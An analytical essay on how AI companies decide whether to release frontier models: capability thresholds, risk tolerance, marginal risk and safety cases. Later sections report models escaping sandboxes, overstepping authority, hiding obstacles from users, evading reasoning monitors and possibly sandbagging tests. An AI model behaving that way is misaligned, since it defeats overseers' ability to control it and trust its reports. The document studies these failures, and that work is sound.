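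METR was willing to accept the conclusion largely because of outside evidence. It had measured the model's abilities itself, and the public had used Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field of science. Much of this evidence existed only because Anthropic had released the model, so it could not have informed the decision to release it. By the time METR published its review in May, Anthropic had a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, which the review did not cover.

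METR recommended that future surveys include more participants, use neutral wording, and either offer an option such as "below 1%" or let people enter any percentage. It also wanted to know what access the participants had had to the model, and for how long. It suggested other measures that might give earlier warning, such as how fast algorithms are becoming more efficient and how much Anthropic spends on different inputs to AI research. The survey changes would take almost no effort, so Anthropic should adopt them if it runs another survey.

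### What replaced the saturated tests

Anthropic had changed both the evidence and the threshold by the time it released Claude Opus 5 in July 2026. Under the new wording, a model reaches the threshold if it can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI progress accelerates dramatically, probably because of automation. This is a much higher bar than replacing an entry-level researcher. A model that could do every junior job at Anthropic but no senior one would have crossed the old threshold but might not cross the new one.

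Anthropic says it used the same method for Opus 5 as for Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Mythos 5. The most important evidence was that staff had used the model extensively in their daily work, and it did not seem close to replacing them, especially the more senior ones.

To measure acceleration, Anthropic used an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. Opus 5 scored 162.1, with a 95% confidence interval from 158.0 to 167.3, and Mythos 5 scored 161.3. Both scores were above the earlier trend. Anthropic saw no further acceleration between the two models but called the evidence inconclusive. Its internal measures of how much AI speeds up its research showed substantial help with well-defined engineering work, but no sustained doubling in the pace of progress due to AI.

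Anthropic's wording became more confident between February, when it described a grey zone, and July, when it wrote that Opus 5 was "not close" to substituting for its researchers. The higher threshold probably explains much of the change. The automated tests don't explain it, since Opus 5 beat the top human standard on all but two of them.

The new evidence is better than the old in some ways, because months of real work involve the ambiguous problems that the kernel task lacks. But outsiders can check even less of it. The survey had a question, a sample and a count that METR could criticize. Anthropic publishes only some of its internal measures, for competitive reasons, and gives no figures for its staff's impressions. A sustained doubling is also a late warning. Models will have been speeding up research for some time before anyone can observe the doubling, but an if-then promise is supposed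 to get safeguards ready beforehand.

For biology, Anthropic replaced CBRN-4 with CB-2, the threshold for novel weapons. It also stopped using some of its old pass marks as thresholds. In February, a score above 0.8 on the long virology tasks counted as evidence that a model had reached ASL-3 capability, but in July 0.8 was described as a "benchmark of notable capability". Opus 5 exceeded several such benchmarks, including those for designing RNA sequences and predicting which altered virus shells would assemble correctly, but these results did not settle whether it had reached CB-2.

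Anthropic decided that question mainly by comparing Opus 5 with Mythos 5, which it judged the stronger model. In one exercise, each model had 24 hours and $10,000 to design 30 proteins that would bind to one target protein but not to a near-identical one. Mythos 5 delivered all 30. An early version of Opus 5 delivered 17 unranked designs on its first attempt and none on its second, because it kept getting stuck checking its own work.

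This evidence is useful because it comes from a long, open-ended task, but three runs are very few. The weakness might also disappear with a better harness or a little more training. Comparing a model with a stronger one is reassuring only if the company has good evidence that the stronger one is below the threshold.

The later judgments that Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2 had not reached the capability threshold also depended on people deciding whether each model's remaining weaknesses were serious enough to keep it below. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic conceded versions of his objections at several points in its August 2026 report but left its conclusions unchanged.

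### Acting when unsure

A company that can't tell whether a model has crossed a threshold can act as if it has. Anthropic does this for CB-1, the threshold for helping people with basic technical training make known weapons. The company finds it hard to say with full confidence whether its models have reached CB-1, but has applied the matching protections since models such as Sonnet 4.6.

Anthropic took a similar approach to AI R&D-4. When it released Opus 4.5, it promised to write a report on the risk of sabotage for every more capable model, to avoid relying on a subjective judgement. It wrote one for Opus 4.6, and METR (2026) reviewed that report separately. The threshold required such a report and ASL-3 security, which was already in place. So Anthropic roughly met the requirements, although it said Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold.

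OpenAI acted on an uncertain result before it reached a firmer judgement. On August 7, 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI could not rule out that its unreleased Astra model had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls. On September 1, it announced that the model had reached Critical, and it limited access to the full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers.

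OpenAI could probably reach a firm answer within a month because a working exploit proves the ability, whereas nobody can ethically run the equivalent test for a pandemic weapon. Having a threshold also mattered. Opus 4.6 had saturated all of Anthropic's cyber tests in February, but Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold for it to cross. Anthropic added monitoring and worked on harder tests, but did not formally classify the model.

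The argument for precaution is strongest when the safeguards impose little burden. Anthropic says it implemented ASL-3 protections at a reasonable cost. If a missed danger could kill many people and the protections mostly inconvenience some biologists, it makes sense to apply them well before anyone is sure the model is dangerous. This also lets staff work on the safeguards instead of arguing about exactly where a model stands.

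One objection is that thresholds become uninformative if companies routinely treat them as crossed. The label "CB-1" then covers both models that could barely help an amateur and models that would help a great deal. Anthropic says that once the protections are in place, it may discuss in less detail whether a model has crossed a threshold, which tells outsiders less and gives Anthropic less reason to build tests that could answer the question. Anthropic also found that its own uncertainty made a weak case for action by governments and other companies, who are unlikely to accept burdensome rules just because one developer can't rule out that its model has crossed a threshold.

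I expect this objection to matter less than the risk of waiting for proof, at least for ASL-3. A company can also answer most of it by publishing its estimate of how likely the model is to need the precaution. Governments learn much more from "We are applying these protections, and we think there is a 20% chance that the model needs them" than from "we cannot rule it out". If the estimate rises to 60% for the next model, everybody can see the change, even though the safeguards are the same.

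Precaution is much harder at the higher levels, where the safeguards may be expensive or may not exist. According to a RAND report that Anthropic cites, the report's strongest security standard, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, is "currently not possible". A company that treated a model as needing such security would have to withhold the model or admit that it could not meet its own standard. So far, Anthropic has acted on its doubts when this meant applying protections it already had or writing a report. But when it had substantial doubts about whether Opus 4.6 had crossed the CBRN-4 threshold, which would have called for ASL-4 safeguards, it concluded that the model had not.

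## How much risk is acceptable

Suppose a company has tested a model as well as it can and still sees a 2% chance that the model could help somebody make a pandemic weapon. More tests might change that estimate, but they can't determine whether 2% is low enough. That depends on how many people could die, how much good the model would do, and how the benefits and risks would be distributed. A pandemic would endanger people who have never heard of the model as well as those who benefit from it.

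AI companies have mostly avoided giving a figure for acceptable risk. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) criticised their safety policies for lacking a well-defined risk tolerance, and ten months later *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found the same gap at almost every company it assessed. For more than fifty years, other industries have argued about how much risk to accept.

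### What people tolerate and what they want

In a 1969 article, *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk*, the engineer Chauncey Starr tried to infer how much risk people accept from their behaviour. He compared deaths per hour of exposure with a rough money value for the benefit of activities such as driving, flying, hunting and smoking. At similar levels of benefit, people tolerated about 1,000 times as much risk from activities they chose, such as hunting, as from those they could hardly avoid, such as using electric power. The tolerated risk also rose roughly with the cube of the benefit, so people accepted about eight times the risk for twice the benefit.

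Starr's method assumes that people accept the risks they live with, but they may not know about those risks or be able to escape them. In *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (1978), Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues instead asked 76 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, to rate the risks and benefits of 30 activities and technologies and say how much risk would be acceptable from each. The members considered most of the current risks too high and saw little connection between how risky an activity was and how beneficial it was. However, they would accept more risk from activities they considered more beneficial. The level they would accept also depended on qualities such as how new and how dreaded the risk was.

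Seventy-six members of one organisation aren't representative of a whole country, but both studies support strict limits on new, dreaded risks that people haven't chosen to run. The risk of an AI catastrophe fits that description for most of its potential victims.

### A fixed limit

Regulators in many industries set a risk threshold, a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm, whatever causes it. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) collects examples. In American civil aviation, the chance of a failure that prevents a plane from continuing to fly and landing safely should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. Under the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's safety goals, reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to a nearby resident's overall risk of dying in an accident.

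A fixed limit stops a company from looking at its results and then deciding they are fine. It also lets the company treat different harms consistently. If cyberattacks and biological weapons have the same limit in expected deaths, the company can see which needs more work.

The difficulty is choosing the number. For a single event that kills 1,000 people, Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable probability ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion a year, depending on the industry and country. British authorities consider a yearly probability above one in 10,000 unacceptable for transporting dangerous substances. The Swiss environment office sets that limit at one in a billion for fixed installations and tunnels.

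If an AI company adopted the British limit, a model with a 2% chance of being dangerous would meet it only if a dangerous model had less than a 0.5% chance per year of causing such a disaster. Under the Swiss limit, that chance would have to be below one in 20 million. Evaluations of the model don't measure this chance, because it depends on how many people want to commit mass murder, what else they need, and how well the police and hospitals respond.

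The company must also decide which risks the limit covers and over what period. American rocket launches used to have three separate limits of 30 in a million, for debris, toxic release and blast. Regulators replaced them with one limit of 100 in a million, about the sum of the three. If an AI company split biological risk into ten threat models and gave each the full limit, it would allow ten times as much risk in total. Koessler and colleagues suggest that counting harm over 12 months would fit the business cycle, but note that a biological weapon might take several years to develop, so its harm would fall outside the count.

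### Reducing risk until the next step costs too much

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) uses such limits only for very high and very low risks. A yearly risk of death above 1 in 1,000 for a worker, or 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public, is normally unacceptable. A yearly risk below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. Between these levels, whoever creates the risk has to keep reducing it until the cost of a further reduction would be grossly out of proportion to its benefit. Engineers call this ALARP, for "as low as reasonably practicable".

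To see what "grossly" adds, imagine a safeguard that halves a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of a disaster killing 1,000 people. It saves 0.05 lives a year on average. If a regulator values a life at £2 million, the benefit is £100,000 a year, and the safeguard fails an ordinary cost-benefit test if it costs more than that. If the regulator takes "grossly" to mean tenfold, the company has to install it unless it costs more than £1 million a year.

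A company just inside a fixed risk limit can stop working on safety, but ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") requires it to keep adding good protections as long as they take little money or effort. That seems right for AI, where many safeguards are easy and inexpensive to apply once built. Anthropic did something similar when it applied its existing protections to models that might not have needed them.

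Critics quoted by Koessler and colleagues find ALARP vague and think it can lead to harmful caution and hold back innovation. The vagueness is a bigger problem for AI than for factories. An inspector who has seen a hundred chemical plants knows what a reasonable one spends on valves, but only a few companies build frontier models, and each is the main judge of what its own safeguards cost and achieve.

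### Weighing expected harm against the cost of withholding

A company can also compare the two mistakes it might make. Let p be the remaining probability that the model is dangerous, H the harm from releasing a dangerous model, and C the cost of withholding a model, including what its users lose. The company should release if

p × H < C

and the cut-off for p is therefore C/H. If the harm is 20 times the cost of withholding, the cut-off is 5%. A model left at 11% after testing stays unreleased, and a model left at 2% goes out. These are the two figures worked out earlier for a 30% prior and detection probabilities (d) of 0.7 and 0.95.

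| Harm, as a multiple of the cost of withholding | Cut-off | Model at 11% | Model at 2% | Value of raising d from 0.7 to 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20% | Release | Release | 0.38 C |
| 20 | 5% | Hold | Release | 0.53 C |
| 100 | 1% | Hold | Hold | 0 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | Hold | Hold | 0 |

The last column gives the most a company should pay for better tests on a model that has already passed the weaker ones. In the earlier example, 790 of 1,000 models passed, and 90 of those were dangerous. When the harm is 20 C, a company that does no more testing holds all 790, which costs 790 C. Better tests reveal 75 of the dangerous models. The company holds those and releases the other 715, including 15 dangerous ones, which costs 75 C plus 15 × 20 C, or 375 C. The saving is 415 C, or about 0.53 C for each of the 790 models. The cost of the tests includes any delay they cause.

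When the harm is 100 C, the better tests are worth nothing, because the company would hold the model whatever the results. To get below the 1% cut-off, the company would need a d of about 0.98, which would require nearly perfect coverage and elicitation. It would probably do better to work on safeguards. If classifiers prevented 90% of the harm, H would fall to 10 C and the cut-off would rise to 10%, so the company could release the model at 2%.

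Nobody knows H very well, and the high estimates affect the cut-off most. If H is equally likely to be 10 C or 1,000 C, its average is 505 C and the cut-off is about 0.2%. Using the midpoint on a logarithmic scale, 100 C, would give a cut-off of 1%, which is five times as lax.

Of the methods described so far, only this one counts what people lose when a company withholds a useful model, such as a year's delay in finding a treatment. It also requires a company to state its estimates of H and C so that others can dispute them. But *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes cost-benefit analysis as a poor fit for safety-critical decisions under great uncertainty, partly because nobody can price some of the harms and public benefits. The paper mentions an alternative from climate planning, which is to test each option against many plausible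 futures and look for one that does tolerably well in most of them.

The cut-off also depends on whose costs and benefits are counted. A company can easily see its own lost revenue, but most of the harm would fall on other people. If it uses its revenue for C and its likely legal bills for H, the cut-off will be far too high. Revenue is also a poor measure of the public's benefit. Maritime regulators used airline revenues to work out how much benefit justifies one death, and Koessler and colleagues point out that this approach would miss many benefits of AI, such as basic scientific advances.

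Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy requires each Risk Report to explain whether the company believes the benefits justify the risks, but it doesn't require numbers for either.

### Using a risk limit to set a capability threshold

Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies set risk thresholds but not rely on them to decide whether to release a model. Under their approach, a company first defines how much risk is acceptable, then models how an AI system's abilities could lead to harm, and finally finds the level of ability at which the risk would exceed the limit. That level becomes the capability threshold that the company tests against.

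The earlier example of software developers attacking their own employer's network shows what this would add, because its threshold of a 10% success rate was only an assumption. Suppose the government will tolerate a 1% yearly chance of a successful attack and expects one insider to try every five years, or 0.2 attempts a year. The yearly risk is then about 0.2 times the success rate, so the threshold should be 5%. If the companies' own monitoring would stop half of the attacks, the threshold should be 10%, as the example assumed.

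This detour makes sense because people can measure abilities much better than risks. AI has caused few disasters to learn from. Companies know what their models can do, while governments know more about terrorists and weak points in infrastructure, so neither has all the relevant information. A company that had to stay below a risk limit would also be tempted to produce a low estimate. Koessler and colleagues suggest making this harder by asking separate assessors about separate steps, such as acquiring a pathogen and releasing it, so that no single assessor controls the overall estimate.

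Even then, they want risk estimates to inform decisions without dictating them. A company whose estimate exceeds the limit could have to notify its board or a regulator, or run more evaluations. They expect companies to rely more on the estimates if the estimates improve, and they consider regulators the most legitimate choice to set the limits. This arrangement is sensible, although it doesn't remove the uncertainty. The figure of one attempt every five years is still a guess, but somebody makes it openly and before the test results arrive.

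### What the existing thresholds leave out

Companies' capability thresholds mostly describe what could go wrong and leave out how likely it is. Ziosi and colleagues argue that this makes safeguards hard to justify or calibrate, because nobody has tied them to a specific amount of harm. They also find that companies often leave no safety margin, although the EU's code of practice calls for one that allows for weak elicitation, improvements to the model after testing, and users who get around the safeguards.

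Companies also usually judge each risk separately and have no stated method for adding them up. Adding them up can change the decision. Suppose a model has a 4% chance of being dangerous in each of four unrelated ways, and each danger would do 20 C of harm. Each risk passes the 5% cut-off, since its expected harm is 0.8 C. But the four together come to 3.2 C, and the company incurs the cost of withholding, C, only once, so it should withhold the model. Ziosi and colleagues note that risks are hard to add up when one is economic damage and another is discrimination or a loss of trust.

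Several proposals since 2025 address what form a risk limit for AI should take. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) proposes categories based on expected harm, each with safeguards that the company specifies in advance. *CENTRY* (2026) proposes a "risk budget", which caps how much each component of an AI system may contribute to expected harm. The EU code gives an example of how a company might express a risk, as a probability of "X-Y%" combined with damage of "X-Y EUR", and leaves the company to supply the numbers.

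*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) comes closer to a usable limit. It recommends that companies at least identify any "substantial" increase in risk over standard tools such as internet search, and defines substantial as greater than detectable. But what a company can detect depends on how thoroughly it tests, so it could keep an increase from counting as substantial by running a smaller trial. Even the laboratory trial with 153 novices was too small to reliably detect a doubling of the odds.

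### Comparing a model with what already exists

Marginal risk is the risk that a model adds to a baseline. If terrorists could already do most of the damage with a search engine, it makes little sense to attribute all of it to a model. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes a way to estimate marginal risk. Researchers break an attack into steps and estimate each step without AI, using historical frequencies, case studies and expert reviewers. Then they estimate the same steps with AI, and the difference is the marginal risk. The method works less well for loss of control over AI, because that risk has no baseline without AI.

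Koessler and colleagues add that the company should report the increase in absolute terms, since a 5% increase in deaths would be a disaster for heart attacks but hardly noticeable for shark attacks.

How much risk a new model appears to add depends heavily on the baseline. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates a "pre-AI" baseline, such as the technology of 2023, from a "post-AI" baseline that includes the most dangerous models already available, and finds that developers are inconsistent about which they use. With a post-AI baseline, a company can argue that its model adds little risk because rivals' models are already as dangerous.

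Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors. OpenAI has the most detailed clause, which allows it to relax its safeguards if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first judge that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and it promises to announce the change and to remain more protective than the other developer. Meta goes further and builds the comparison into its threshold, which a model reaches only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario.

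Google DeepMind's position is less clear. In February 2025 it wrote that its adoption of protective measures might depend on whether others adopted similar ones, but it removed that sentence in September. Williams and colleagues interpret the September version as allowing weaker security when public models with weaker protections have similar abilities. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* interprets it more broadly, as allowing the company to use such comparisons to justify deployment.

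The argument for these clauses is that if anyone can get the same dangerous help from a rival's model, a company that spends months on safeguards loses customers and may prevent very little harm.

But to rely on the argument, a company has to know that the rival's model is as capable, that its safeguards are weaker, and that relaxing its own would not add to the total risk. Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can establish any of this reliably. Companies struggle to measure their own models, and they can't see all of a competitor's protections. Some harms also grow with the number of users. If a rival's chatbot gives bad advice to suicidal people, a second chatbot that does the same will reach people the first didn't. An attacker might also combine two models with different strengths to do what neither could do alone.

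If several companies use the argument at once, each may release a model it would have held alone. In the cut-off example, a company should hold the model left at 11% because H is 20 C. But if a rival is about to release an equally dangerous model and 90% of the harm would happen anyway, the company counts only the remaining 2 C, its cut-off rises to 50%, and it releases. If the rival makes the same calculation about this company, it releases too.

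*marginal risk is bs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects to the idea of marginal risk. The post gives the example of a hypothetical laboratory that works on dangerous viruses, with security so poor that it has a 1% chance each month of causing a pandemic. A second laboratory with the same odds would not make the first one's conduct any better, and would raise the chance of a pandemic to nearly 2% a month.

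In the exchange that followed, one person suggested that with three to ten frontier developers, each developer's marginal risk should be only three to ten times smaller than the total. The reply in *marginal risk is bs* gives the example of three developers, each with an independent 80% chance of causing a catastrophe. The total risk is 99.2%, but it would be 96% without the third developer, who therefore adds only 3.2 percentage points, about a thirtieth of the total. By this measure, a developer looks safer when the others are more reckless. That is a good reason not to use marginal risk alone to judge whether a company is behaving acceptably, even though it correctly predicts how little would change if that company stopped.

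### Anthropic's promise to pause

In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to pause except in an "extreme emergency", in which a reckless actor was close to causing a global catastrophe. Even then, it would act only in consultation with governments. In October 2024 it widened the exception to cover a rival that had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

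Version 3.0, from February 2026, dropped the unilateral commitment altogether because Anthropic reasoned that the total risk depends on every developer. It argued that if careful developers paused, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones could no longer do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic wrote that this had not happened yet but looked likely enough to prepare for.

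Anthropic still makes narrower promises about a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could fit two years of AI progress at the recent pace into one year. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay its own until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all the competitors with such models can make that argument, it will delay until its own safety measures are at least as good. If a competitor only adopts one better safeguard that Anthropic could feasibly adopt too, Anthropic will try to match it but won't necessarily delay its model.

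Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite at Anthropic, has defended it in his own name. He thinks a pause by one company would probably achieve little in current conditions, because some rivals close behind would treat it as an opportunity. The evidence of danger would still be ambiguous, so the company would also look alarmist and persuade few people. Reaching the next level of security would have required stopping for perhaps years, and he believes companies work harder towards goals that are ambitious but achievable. He does not rule out that a unilateral pause could be right one day, but doubts anyone can specify the circumstances in advance.

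A severe penalty for finding a danger gives people a reason not to find it. Karnofsky says everyone at Anthropic knew that, under the old policy, declaring a model over one of the higher thresholds could badly damage the company. He felt enormous pressure to find that models were below those thresholds, although he does not think Anthropic made unreasonable decisions. His account fits what happened with Claude Opus 4.6, when the company followed up only on the survey answers that pointed to danger.

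But removing the penalty relieves only part of the pressure, because a company that admits its model is dangerous can still lose customers and attract regulators. The admission also now obliges it to do less. The remaining promises depend on evidence about competitors that Anthropic will rarely have, as Karnofsky largely accepts. He also concedes that Anthropic let people believe the original promise was firmer than it was. Outsiders who relied on that promise have good reason to trust the next one less.

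Anthropic attaches conditions to arguments from marginal risk. If it thinks the industry's total risk is high and proceeds partly because rivals are dangerous anyway, it must use its Risk Report to compare its models and safeguards with theirs, explain the benefits of continuing, and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that oversees the company, must approve the report. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if their marginal contribution is small.

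### How small increases add up

That last promise matters because marginal risk can stay small while total risk grows. Suppose six companies each release four models a year, and each allows a new model to be up to 10% riskier than the riskiest one already available. If every release uses the full allowance, the risk grows by a factor of 1.1 to the 24th power, or almost ten, in one year, even though every company has followed its rule and truthfully reported small increases.

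Williams and colleagues call this the "boiling frog" effect, and warn that standards could also collapse suddenly if one company's defection led several others to relax their safeguards at once. They contrast the practice of using the least careful rival as a benchmark with European transport regulation, which requires a new system to be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art.

*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* recommends that developers state which baseline they use and be ready to reduce the total risk by the time it becomes unacceptable. They could also compare every model to the same fixed baseline, such as the technology of 2023. In the six-company example, the 24th model would then appear almost ten times as risky as the model the year began with, instead of 10% riskier than the one before it.

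## How a release decision is made and checked

Once a company has its test results, its thresholds and a view of how much risk is acceptable, someone still has to decide whether to release the model. In November 2026, OpenAI described how it makes this decision. Its models had broken out of their test environments that summer.

### Reviews at three stages

OpenAI reviews whether a model's combined protections are sufficient for what the model can do and what it can reach, once before it moves from research to internal use and again before it goes to customers. An unchanged model can therefore pass the first review and fail the second because its access has grown.

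During research, OpenAI looks for evidence that the model is aligned but relies mostly on sandboxes and monitoring. It trains frontier models without live internet access. It also evaluates how "monitorable" a model is, meaning how reliably a monitor can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from the model's reasoning and actions. For example, a model is easier to catch cheating if it writes down its plan to cheat.

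On September 20, a research model in training got past these barriers through a flaw in the system that looks up internet addresses, and reached a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that monitoring alerted OpenAI after 15 minutes, but the training run stopped only about two and a half hours later. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. It also built a control system that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of a command. If someone gives the command promptly, this removes most of the delay.

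Internal use is riskier because employees can connect the model to the wider internet, Slack, code and company systems. OpenAI's handling of its long-running model in July is an example. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* reports that, among other incidents, the model had ignored an instruction to keep its benchmark results private and posted them publicly. Before restoring limited access, OpenAI built new tests from the failures, improved the model's alignment on long tasks, began monitoring whole sequences of actions, and gave users more control.

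KBC's *OpenAI scraps rollout of new model over safety concerns* reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company wants development to be safe everywhere but has an "extremely high bar" for models it ships to users. A higher bar for release makes sense because customers far outnumber staff and include attackers. But staff sometimes use versions without the usual guardrails, and those versions can access the code that trains the next model, so it is not obvious that the internal bar should be much lower.

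Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's leadership makes decisions on the advice of the Safety Advisory Group. But the November account says only that the group "may" review the company's determinations, so it is unclear which decisions the group has to see.

### What a safety case adds to a table of scores

A table of scores leaves readers to work out for themselves why the scores mean that a model is safe. In a safety case, the company has to write that argument down. Take the earlier example of a company that will release a model only if the chance that it is dangerous is below 5%. Its safety case could be as short as this:

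- Claim: the chance that the model has the dangerous ability is below 5%.
- Evidence: every test in the suite came back clean.
- Assumptions: the chance was 30% before testing, and the programme would reveal the ability 95% of the time if the model had it.

On these assumptions the remaining chance is about 2%, and the claim holds. If the programme would reveal the ability only 70% of the time rather than 95%, the remaining chance is 11% and the claim fails, even though the scores are the same. A reviewer can't see this problem from the scores alone, but with the safety case they can ask where the 95% came from and whether anyone checked it by planting a known behaviour in a model.

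Apollo Research, for example, is now assessing whether OpenAI's models could engage in "subversion", meaning covertly working against their developers' intentions. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes the four claims that Apollo will examine. The table adds the main kind of evidence for each claim and an assumption that the evidence seems to need. The assumptions are not Apollo's.

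| Claim | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Training did not incentivise subversion | Training data and records of changes made during training | Reviewers can recognise such an incentive |
| Strong evaluations and red-teaming do not elicit subversion | Test results | The model does not behave better because it recognises the test |
| Models have not attempted subversion during internal use | Monitoring records | The monitors would have flagged an attempt |
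| The reasoning behind subversion would be detectable | Tests of the monitors | The model can't hide its reasoning when it matters |

The claim about internal use depends on the claim about detectable reasoning, because an empty monitoring log is weak evidence if the monitor can miss an attempt. OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra, which it released in November, was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors of its written reasoning in some tests, and that it showed more signs of evaluation awareness. Unlike a table of scores, the safety case shows that these two results weaken every claim except the one about training. They don't refute the claims, because monitors that see a model's actions as well as its reasoning can still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape, as Mowshowitz acknowledges in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

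A company that writes its own safety case can still choose convenient assumptions, but the safety case lets other people dispute them one at a time.

### One model held back and the next one released

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Jain said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its scope and authorisation, or on how it reported its work to users, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Mint reports that in internal tests the model sometimes carried on without asking permission, used outside tools when this was unsafe, and failed to tell users accurately what it had done. OpenAI planned to keep the same base model, look for the cause, and use reinforcement learning to reward the right behaviour, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels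 GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*. It did sell the smaller GPT-6.1 Sol.

GPT-6.1 Astra had improved on "laziness", a tendency to give up when a task gets hard. Jain described a trade-off between avoiding laziness and staying within scope. A model that stops at every obstacle will rarely exceed its authority, so a pass mark for scope alone would favour a model that does very little. OpenAI needs a minimum for both and has to decide how much of one to give up for the other. In the statement, Jain did not give a score or say what score would have been enough.

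Seven weeks later, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol. The alignment section of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) includes a test of "blocker deception", which apparently concerns whether a model hides obstacles from the user. In the highlights that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI says the new models performed about the same on most alignment tests as GPT-6 Astra, which went on sale in September, but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work. They were also less resistant to jailbreaks, which OpenAI partly fixed by adjusting which high-risk requests they refuse.

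These highlights don't show how GPT-6.2 Astra, the released model, compares with GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI shelved. One of GPT-6.1 Astra's faults was the way it reported its work, and GPT-6.2 Astra is also somewhat worse than GPT-6 Astra at this. It may well be much better than GPT-6.1 Astra, since OpenAI knew what was wrong and had time to train against it, but readers would need results for all three models on the same tests to know.

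Neither Jain's statement nor the highlights include a pass mark for alignment that OpenAI had set beforehand. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* recommends specifying risk thresholds in advance, committing to safeguards at each threshold, and being ready to pause if those safeguards are not in place. Without a published pass mark, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI applied the same standard in September and November or relaxed it. Still, OpenAI gave up a planned launch of its flagship model, which is fairly strong evidence that it had a standard of some kind.

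The capability thresholds were public in advance. OpenAI determined that both GPT-6.2 models were at Critical for cybersecurity and High for biology, and that Astra was also at High for AI self-improvement. Reaching these levels required OpenAI to have safeguards but did not prevent a release.

PYMNTS's *OpenAI Unlocks Cyber Power as Google Slashes AI Costs* objects that OpenAI put comparable hacking abilities on general sale two weeks after restricting them to vetted security teams. The objection is partly unfair, because only a small, separately approved group gets the version that refuses fewer hacking requests. But it does show that if the underlying ability is on general sale, the release decision depends on the refusals and monitoring working. That makes the weaker resistance to jailbreaks more worrying than another few points on a hacking test.

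### Do companies explain why their results indicate safety?

The 2025 review mentioned at the start gave examples of unexplained results from all three companies. OpenAI's o3 matched or beat human experts on three of four biology tests and was close to saturating the fourth, yet OpenAI didn't explain why it judged the model to be below its High threshold. Google DeepMind gave Gemini 2.5 Pro's results on six multiple-choice tests with no human scores for comparison. Anthropic mentioned thresholds for many of its tests but mostly didn't explain what the thresholds meant. The review recommended that companies explain how they interpreted their results and what would have changed their minds, which would take very little work.

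*Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) found that most companies reported either what a model could do before safeguards or how it behaved afterwards, but not both. The researchers tested four models on questions about dangerous chemistry, then rewrote the questions as requests an attacker might make. GPT-4o and o1 both answered 70% to 75% of the questions correctly, but GPT-4o complied with half of the dangerous requests and o1 with fewer than 15%. Someone who saw only the knowledge scores would have considered GPT-4o and o1 equally dangerous. The models tested are now obsolete, and the researchers admit that they chose their cut-offs arbitrarily.

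The 2025 complaint about hacking no longer really applies to the GPT-6.2 card, because OpenAI concedes that the models have the dangerous ability and bases its case on safeguards.

OpenAI has to explain why Astra reached High on AI self-improvement and Sol did not. It names five tests, including finding the cause of failed experiments and training a small language model faster. Mowshowitz considers the tests good enough when combined with experience from internal use. He also points out that the two models score very close together on OpenAI's version of a general capability index, though they differ widely on several other tests. The close index scores make OpenAI's reason for rating the models differently more important.

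The biology results conflict. GPT-6 Astra declined slightly on OpenAI's own High-level tests, but an outside evaluator, Sequitur Research, found large improvements. Another, SecureBio, found mixed results, and two experts thought Astra was weak at coming up with threats. Mowshowitz suspects that the model recognised some tests and held back, although he has no proof. He doubts that it has reached Critical but isn't confident. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing an outside result that disagrees with its own, but it now needs to explain which result it believes and why, rather than only list the scores.

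On alignment, the highlights mostly show that the models resemble their predecessor, which is reassuring only if the predecessor was safe enough. *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, a LessWrong post, disputes that it was. It argues that several of OpenAI's claims about GPT-6 Astra's alignment were unjustified and that some of the apparent improvements were warning signs.

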